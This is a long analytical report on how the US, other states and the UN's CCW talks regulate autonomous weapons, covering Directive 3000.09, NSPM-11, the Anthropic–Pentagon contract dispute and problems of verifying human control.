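The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and lets officials set the thresholds. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, but an official could accept far fewer without violating the directive.

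The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, as these examples show.

| Weapon and use | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that dives onto a warehouse its pilot marked | No | Semi-autonomous, if nobody intends to use it in an autonomous mode |
| A gun on a crewed ship that fires at a salvo of missiles while an operator watches | No | Supervised defence against equipment |
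| A supervised drone that hunts for one type of armoured vehicle | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
| A drone that picks out soldiers by itself | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only equipment as targets |
| A drone that finds radars and jams them | Probably not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| A drone flown through a fibre-optic cable until impact | Probably not | The directive does not cover weapons that an operator guides manually |

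The exemption for defensive weapons is easy to justify for incoming missiles, which may leave no time for approval and carry no civilians. But the text does not exclude targets with people inside. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop it, would probably be exempt, and Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons covered by the directive still need testing and a legal review, so the exemption removes only the check by senior officials.

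The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon now has to notify Congress of any waiver and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Outsiders know very little about how the Pentagon's review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 statement that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, which had been created seven years earlier. Officials still would not discuss particular weapons in October 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Officials could have rejected every weapon, or the services could have avoided the review by designing only exempt ones.

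Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders saw the early version as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions turned a vague process into one that a weapons programme could complete, without adding major new limits.

### Why the directive does not put a person in the loop

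The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require manual control, so people can exercise that judgment before launch. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations.

Pentagon spokespeople describe a stricter policy than the one in Directive 3000.09. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and its approval procedure for autonomous weapons would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains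 Widespread* corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 version.

The official's statement is a weak guarantee about future weapons, because the military can change its practice without changing any rule. The statement may still describe current practice accurately.

The directive also covers only weapon systems, so a language model that sorts intelligence and proposes targets to an officer may fall outside it, even if the officer relies heavily on the model. Other Pentagon guidelines for AI apply, but they are looser. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements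 did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. On three, officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the others.

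### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which describes how the armed forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg later obtained the text. According to Bloomberg's report, as carried by NDTV, a new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop.

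The chapter is about the future, and doctrine does not approve weapons, so a drone built on this model would still have to go through Directive 3000.09. The document also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

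The same revision expanded the guidance on protecting civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. NOTUS reports that the Americans had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

Some targeting experts think more AI could prevent such errors, for example by checking each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to examine. This use seems promising because software that can only issue warnings cannot start an attack. It would need current maps, though, and someone with time to investigate each warning.

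### Whether the Pentagon has updated the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and it requires the directive to be reviewed every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

In late September, after the deadline, the government had still not published the new version, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that summarises The Washington Post. The 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can tell what any update has changed.

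The Pentagon may have issued the update privately. NSPM-11 requires it to issue a new version but doesn't require it to make that version public, and the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public. Congress should find out either way, because a 2023 law gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive and explain it.

The update has to be consistent with the policy in NSPM-11, which is to speed up the military's use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to require that AI systems be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this would rule out a drone that hunts for targets without a radio link, since nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. The Pentagon could avoid that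 result by counting limits set before launch as control.

A more worrying sign comes from the Geneva talks, where The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had deleted several safeguards from a United Nations text, including one that would have had people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Some of the deleted passages resemble requirements in the 2023 directive. But the deletions do not show that the Pentagon will drop these requirements, because a government can reject an international obligation and still keep the same rule at home.

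A Senate version of the annual defence bill would turn parts of the directive's testing procedure into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill defines that phrase no better than the directive does. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

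None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. The House of Representatives narrowly passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced since, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in October. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could make a difference by setting out in law the human role in decisions about force.

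### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. He wants the command to combine buying drones with using them, so that troops and engineers can adapt quickly, as happens in Ukraine (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command.

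Under an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to discuss the Autonomous Warfare Command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team expects the defence secretary to delegate whatever powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

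For now the command is only a plan. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law and then notify Congress, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and giving it its own budget and buying powers may require legislation. Support for including it in the defence bill looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

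The announcement does not give drones any new permission to fire. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so it would apply to this one. The command and the directive are more likely to conflict over speed. Suppose the command has ten types of autonomous drone and updates the software of each every two weeks, for a total of 260 updates a year. If one in five went well beyond what officials had approved, they would have to consider 52 modified weapons a year, or one a week, and each would need approval both before development and before use. Either the updates would slow down or officials would start to classify fewer of them as substantial changes.

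A Senate proposal for a similar command would also give it authority over operational testing. This could make tests faster and more realistic, because the testers would work alongside the people who fly the drones. But the organisation that wanted a weapon quickly would also judge whether it was ready.

Hegseth has already shortened the reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo he signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The ten days start only then, so the memo does not necessarily shorten the tests. The memo also bars one service from repeating a safety review that another has done for the same system and use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon. This is sensible for a base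 under attack, but the same ten-day deadline would be much riskier for a drone that attacks vehicles on a road.

### Ukraine, Britain, Russia and China

Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and on that narrow point its rule is stricter than the American one. Software may still find possible targets and steer the drone after a person has marked one. Jamming gives the government an obvious reason to discuss with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

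Mykhailo Fedorov described tests in occupied Crimea of drones that select their own targets. These tests may already strain the rule against targeting people. They would fit its wording if the drones attack only equipment, but a lorry usually has a driver, so the rule gives soldiers little protection if software may choose the vehicles they are in.

A British defence rulebook from November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. A wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. Because it depends on context, Britain's version is closer to the American standard than to the strict one that some campaigners want. In the Welsh swarm trial, an operator gave permission to attack, which would satisfy either standard.

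Britain's policy may be about to change. A Russian news site has a one-line mention of a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war. That isn't enough to tell whether ministers have decided anything or whether a person would still approve each strike.

Russia and China have no known public procedure as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders must infer the two countries' rules from what they build and what their diplomats support. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, Russian commanders are either allowed to launch a drone that picks the exact object to hit in a city or face no consequences for doing so. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) also describes how Russia helped weaken the Geneva text, which is consistent with that leniency.

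There is even less evidence about what China allows. Published research from military institutions, such as the HG-STR simulation, shows that Chinese engineers are working on swarms that choose their own targets, but not how commanders would be allowed to use them. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it names no country and gives no examples. The US government is also China's rival and uses the accusation to justify moving faster.

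### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits through its contracts. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, but would not let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It rejected both limits on 27 February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

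Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Better software could eventually make the technology reliable enough, but his second argument would still apply.

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer for it and a company's managers do not. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after a review, so Anthropic was trying to forbid something the government's own rules permit. A supplier with a veto might also withdraw its software in the middle of a war. Anthropic's defenders can reply that every manufacturer decides what its product is fit for, and that a government can buy elsewhere if it disagrees.

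The Pentagon also insists that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, Anthropic was refusing a use that the Pentagon did not need at the time, and the two sides were arguing about who would decide whether to allow it later. Human Rights Watch took the rejection of Anthropic's conditions as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This is somewhat overstated, because a military can refuse a supplier's conditions and still keep strict rules of its own, but the Pentagon was also about to rewrite its rules.

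Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The lawsuits were about whether the government could punish the company for insisting on limits to how the Pentagon uses its product. Neither provisional ruling decided whether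 the Pentagon has to accept such limits, though it does not have to sign a contract it dislikes.

NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though an agency can grant an exception of up to a year.

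The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the text is less direct. A remote switch that turned the model off would clearly violate the policy. A contract term barring the model's use in autonomous weapons would not by itself stop the software from working, so a company could argue that the memorandum allows such a term. Few companies will want to test that argument after what happened to Anthropic.

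### What a supplier's refusal can prevent

A refusal can keep a particular model out of a particular weapon at least for a time, and the delay may be long if that model is much better than the alternatives. The dispute also made public a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed in a confidential contract.

Anthropic's limit concerned weapons that act without a human decision, so it did not cover a model that helps people find targets faster. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, though planners may have prepared many of them in advance and several teams can work at once. Neither NOTUS nor NDTV reports that an AI model picked the school in Minab.

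The limit also depends on what counts as a human decision. An operator who has 7.5 seconds to approve each of eight drones' requests still makes the final decision, so this arrangement could satisfy a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that wanted to prohibit it would have to specify how much time and information the operator needs, and check that the military complied. On a classified network, the supplier might see very little of what users do.

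Other companies can replace the one that refuses. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within about a day of the break with Anthropic. Suppose five companies could provide a suitable model and each had an 80% chance of refusing. If they decided independently, the chance that all five refused would be

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

so the Pentagon would find a supplier about two times in three. Companies also watch each other, and one that has just seen a competitor blacklisted is probably less likely to refuse. NSPM-11 makes a boycott harder still, because it tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, adapt open-source models and develop their own where necessary. Russian developers have already adapted open-weight models without needing their makers' agreement.

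The drones that come closest to choosing their own targets do not need a model like Claude. Scaleout ran image recognition on a board that hobbyists can buy, and the Harpy needs no AI. A refusal by a large AI company matters more for systems like Scout AI's, in which language models plan the mission, and for software that proposes targets to a command post.

The company that builds the drone has more influence because it decides which modes the software has. The makers of the Bumblebee required a person to designate the target, whereas X-Drone built quadcopters that can attack with or without a person doing so. But a buyer with access to the software can change it, and if the drone already carries a recognition network, adding one rule may be enough to let it attack without a person designating the target.

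## What states have agreed internationally

A treaty would be harder to undo than a government's own rules, and it would cover the drones of every state that joined, while a company can withhold only its own products. After more than a decade of talks, states have agreed on a non-binding description of autonomous weapons, some principles for using them and two more years of work, but they have not agreed that any of this will become law.

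### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW is a framework to which states add separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, but any member can block its adoption because the members decide by consensus. The expert group on autonomous weapons chooses its chair the same way, through a "written silence procedure" in which a nominee is appointed unless somebody objects (United Nations, 2022).

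With 128 members, consensus is hard to reach even if almost everyone is willing. If each state had only a 1% chance of objecting and decided independently, the chance that nobody objected would be

$$0.99^{128} \approx 28\%$$

Real governments watch one another, and a small state can stay quiet while a larger one objects for it.

At the previous review conference, in December 2021, a majority of states wanted to open negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking the negotiations. The conference instead told the experts to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings.

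In 2023 the members gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 and worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

Even some states that want a treaty defend making decisions by consensus. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, South Africa's delegate asked for a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Singapore's delegate said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

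### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, though officially it was still the 4th because in den Bosch had proposed stopping the clock. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. By June 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the draft referred to intervention by "a human operating the system". The word "lethal" is misleading, because the December draft also covered weapons used only to destroy objects.

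Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch explained his reading of this paragraph, according to a transcript published by the United Nations. He said that a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended, and that it still counts if people have specified a category of target and the software decides which objects in that category to attack. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people behind the attack have determined themselves.

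This resembles the Pentagon's distinction between a discrete group and a class of target. The Swedish ALMA drone would be covered, because people specified a type of vehicle and the software found one. The Bumblebee would not be covered if it can attack only what a pilot has marked. A drone with both modes, such as the Altius, is harder to classify. Its capability suggests that it always counts, but a person may pick out a specific group of targets in one attack and not in the next. The chair wanted the sentences read together, which leaves room for argument about whether such a drone counts on a mission where a person chose all the targets.

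The prohibitions add little to existing law. Human Rights Watch describes them as restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law, and using such systems would already be unlawful. France's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the report contained clear prohibitions alongside rules for other weapons, an approach that many states had wanted from the start. Cuba's delegate complained that this two-part approach had not been properly preserved. The elements contain no ban on autonomous weapons that target people, although the Red Cross had asked for one.

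For weapons that are not prohibited, the elements list measures to reduce risk. In den Bosch said these measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. States should also reduce bias and conduct legal reviews, and they cannot transfer responsibility for an attack to a machine.

States agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgement". Italy's delegate said people could exercise these directly or indirectly, so the phrase does not settle whether anyone must approve each strike. The Red Cross welcomed the principle but regretted that the report gave developers and soldiers little specific guidance on applying it.

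### What the last changes removed

The December draft was provisional. According to its first lines, no part of it had consensus until the whole text did. The table compares the draft with the adopted elements as delegations and Human Rights Watch described them.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibited if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Prohibition removed |
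| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Changes to the mission | The system must not significantly change it without a person | Removed |
| Changes to the weapon | New review if they significantly affect targeting or expected effects | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
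| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Responsibility | Cannot be transferred to machines | Kept |

The loss of the first rule probably matters most for learned controllers. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The December wording would also have required users to be able to anticipate those effects, which is difficult with software that works on one road and fails on the next. Brazil's delegate regarded this requirement as an existing obligation that the group had failed to recognise. If so, an army must still obey it, but its opponents cannot cite a sentence that all 128 states accepted.

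The group added requirements for reliability, predictability and traceability after the December draft, then removed them, all within nine months. Brazil's delegate said that all the earlier versions referred to these requirements, but the December draft does not contain the terms. Ireland's delegate said they were in the draft of 5 June. They were still there on 3 September, when Chile's delegate, in another United Nations transcript, complained that "explainable" no longer appeared beside them.

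One of the paragraphs In den Bosch deleted said that states "shall" refrain from making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript from 3 September, he said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while changing it to "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. He removed the paragraph and left the question for possible later negotiations. Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, the Philippines and Chile expressed regret or concern.

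The rule on changes to the mission seems to have been dropped even later. On the evening of the adoption, Turkey's delegate was still explaining how her government understood a paragraph about mission parameters. Afterwards, Norway and France both listed the subject among those the text had left out.

Delegates also gave different reasons for the cuts. Austria's delegate blamed a few delegations for demanding fundamental changes at the last minute, and Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on matters such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. Both accounts can be partly true, since late objections leave little time to resolve them.

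### Turkey's reading

Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus only after a long statement of how it understood the elements. Its delegate said that they create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a particular state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it does not accept that the wording reflects customary law binding on all states.

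On this reading, the same sentence commits states to different things. A party to the Protocol must review a new weapon because the treaty requires it, while Turkey, which is not a party, promises only to do any reviews it is already obliged to do.

Turkey also specified that weapons may perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within a mission that a person has authorised. It does not accept that the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, and it opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Other states don't have to adopt this reading, but it shows how much states can disagree about a text agreed by consensus.

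### The November mandate

Before the Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, which failed.

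The compromise gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak gives the agreed word as "develop". In 2028 the group must also advise on the instrument's legal status, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

The 2021 mandate also used the word "elaborate", but only about possible measures. The experts now have to produce an instrument, though it could still be a voluntary code, because a state that refused the word "negotiate" in November can also refuse the word "binding" in 2028. This is progress, but less than Thoni suggested by calling the outcome a "significant achievement".

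The governments want quite different things from those two years:

- **Russia** regards existing law as sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that these weapons could make attacks less harmful, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.
- **The United States** wants more detailed work on how existing law applies, with smaller groups for legal and technical questions. It also proposes that states voluntarily describe their own practice to one another. It opposed a binding agreement in November.
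- **The states seeking a treaty** think the remaining disputes belong in negotiations. Norway's delegate said the group had needed a starting point and now had one. Panama's proposed halving the annual meetings to five days if the group merely repeated its old discussions.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not ask for a treaty. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but noted that China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons. Such a ban would let states develop and stockpile them, so each state would have to trust its rivals not to use theirs.

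Before the experts' last session, the Red Cross urged negotiations in 2027 (ICRC, 2026). At the preparatory meeting, its delegate argued that the group had no more preliminary work to do. Anews reported that after the conference the organisation regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly.

Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate watered down. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition had argued that one year was enough to negotiate a treaty, given how much states had already discussed. It also objected that states had excluded campaigners from many of November's discussions, so outsiders have little evidence of which states made which concessions.

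### Ways around consensus

The United Nations General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a resolution, supported by 156 states, that called on the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states, about 84% of the UN's 193 members, backed a stronger resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It called for states to negotiate an instrument but cannot compel them to do so.

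The number of countries that support a treaty depends on how support is measured. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some point favoured a binding instrument. In September, 76 said they were ready to move to negotiations, and more than 95 supported a treaty at the November conference. Voting for a resolution is much easier for a government than joining a treaty that restricts its own army.

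Article 8 of the CCW offers another route to a treaty. A state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general then asks all the members for their views. If a majority (at least 65 of the 128) agree, he must call a conference open to every state. Seventy members backed negotiations in September, so the treaty's supporters may already have a majority.

Some of the 70 states might still not want to call a conference against the wishes of Russia and the United States. The majority rule also covers only the decision to hold the conference, so if the conference itself worked by consensus, the same opponents could block the protocol there.

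The last option is to leave the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. A group of willing governments, or the General Assembly, could start negotiations without the opponents' consent. Russia's delegate called moving to another forum counterproductive, and India's warned against parallel sets of rules.

Singapore's objection is stronger here, because a treaty without Russia, the United States, Israel or China would not cover many of the armies developing these weapons. It could still restrict the armies that joined and make it awkward for companies in those countries to supply the others. But such commitments can weaken under threat. In 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty, and autonomous drones would be at least as tempting as landmines to a country that expected an invasion.

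### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China could also agree on limits between themselves. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

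The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The most specific commitment is therefore one official's spoken description. The word "involved" would allow a system in which a person approves each strike, but also one in which a commander launched the drone an hour earlier. China's written phrase covers AI in general, but it does not mention weapons or define control.

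In its written summary of the November 2024 meeting between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, the White House recorded that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a precedent for a written promise about drones. But the nuclear decision is rare and belongs to very few people, while a promise about drones would have to cover thousands of attacks by junior soldiers, which may be one reason nobody has published one.

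An earlier summit may produce a more practical result. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. If a drone crossed a border by mistake, officials could use such a channel to explain what had happened, as long as the drones' software did not react before they could talk.

### A rule that a software update can break

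Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets, and an army owned 10,000 drones that recognise vehicles but attack only what a pilot has marked. Inspectors copy the software from 300 of them, chosen at random. If 1% of the fleet secretly had an autonomous mode, the chance of finding at least one such drone would be

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

The result of even a good inspection like this may not last. After the inspectors leave, the army could install an update that makes the drones attack any vehicle the network labels "tank". At five minutes per drone, 20 technicians could update the whole fleet in about 42 hours.

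In den Bosch's emphasis on capability helps only partly. If "capable" means what the installed software can do, the definition did not cover the drones on Monday but did by Wednesday. If it also means what an update could enable, the definition covers almost any drone with a camera and a reasonably powerful computer, including many that armies fly with a human pilot.

The deleted rule on modifications would not have solved this either, because it applied to changes in *existing* autonomous weapons, and these drones were not autonomous before the update. The army would have had to treat the updated drone as a new weapon and review it from the start. The rule would have been more useful for later updates, such as one that taught the drones to recognise tanks with tyres on them. Under the adopted elements, each state decides what its existing law requires for such updates.

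### Who chose the target

Checking an attack afterwards is no easier. A destroyed lorry may look the same whether a pilot or software selected it, as in the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya.

A treaty could require a visible part, such as a radio receiver, on every attack drone. Investigators could look for the antenna in the wreckage, as they did with the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, but they could not tell from a receiver whether anyone was using it. A missing receiver, as with the V2U, would not prove that software chose the target either. Armies facing heavy jamming would also resist a rule that made their drones depend on a radio link.

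Software fingerprints are a more promising idea. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before using each approved version of its software, a state could deposit that version's fingerprint with a neutral body. If a drone's memory survived the crash, the country it hit could calculate the software's fingerprint and compare it with those deposited.

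A match would show that the drone carried approved software, without revealing the code. Somebody trusted by both sides would still have to examine the code to learn what the software did, and Turkey has put on record that the September report does not require states to share it. A mismatch would be suspicious, but the attacker could claim that the victim had tampered with the memory. If the approved software had both a manual and an autonomous mode, neither result would establish whether the operator or the software selected the lorry. For that, investigators would need a record of the operator's commands, which the attacker normally holds.

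States have not come close to agreeing on such a system. The December draft relied on each government to investigate and report its own incidents, with no international inspectors. In September the chair shortened the paragraph on investigations so that it would not interfere in "internal matters", and the group then dropped traceability as well. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges might build some trust, but each state would choose what to disclose.

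States sometimes accept limits on weapons even when nobody can inspect compliance. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since it was adopted. But blinded soldiers would be evidence of a violation, and armies have found other weapons more useful. Injuries from a drone strike are not evidence of whether a person or software chose the target. Armies would also have a strong reason to break a rule requiring human control, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

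A limit on what autonomous weapons may attack would be easier to check than a general requirement for human control. Suppose states allowed these weapons to attack only tanks and military radars, broadly as the Red Cross has proposed, and a drone destroyed a bus. If the attacking state admitted the drone was its own, it would have to say whether software or a person had chosen the bus. If software had, the state would have broken the rule. If a person had, investigators could ask who it was.
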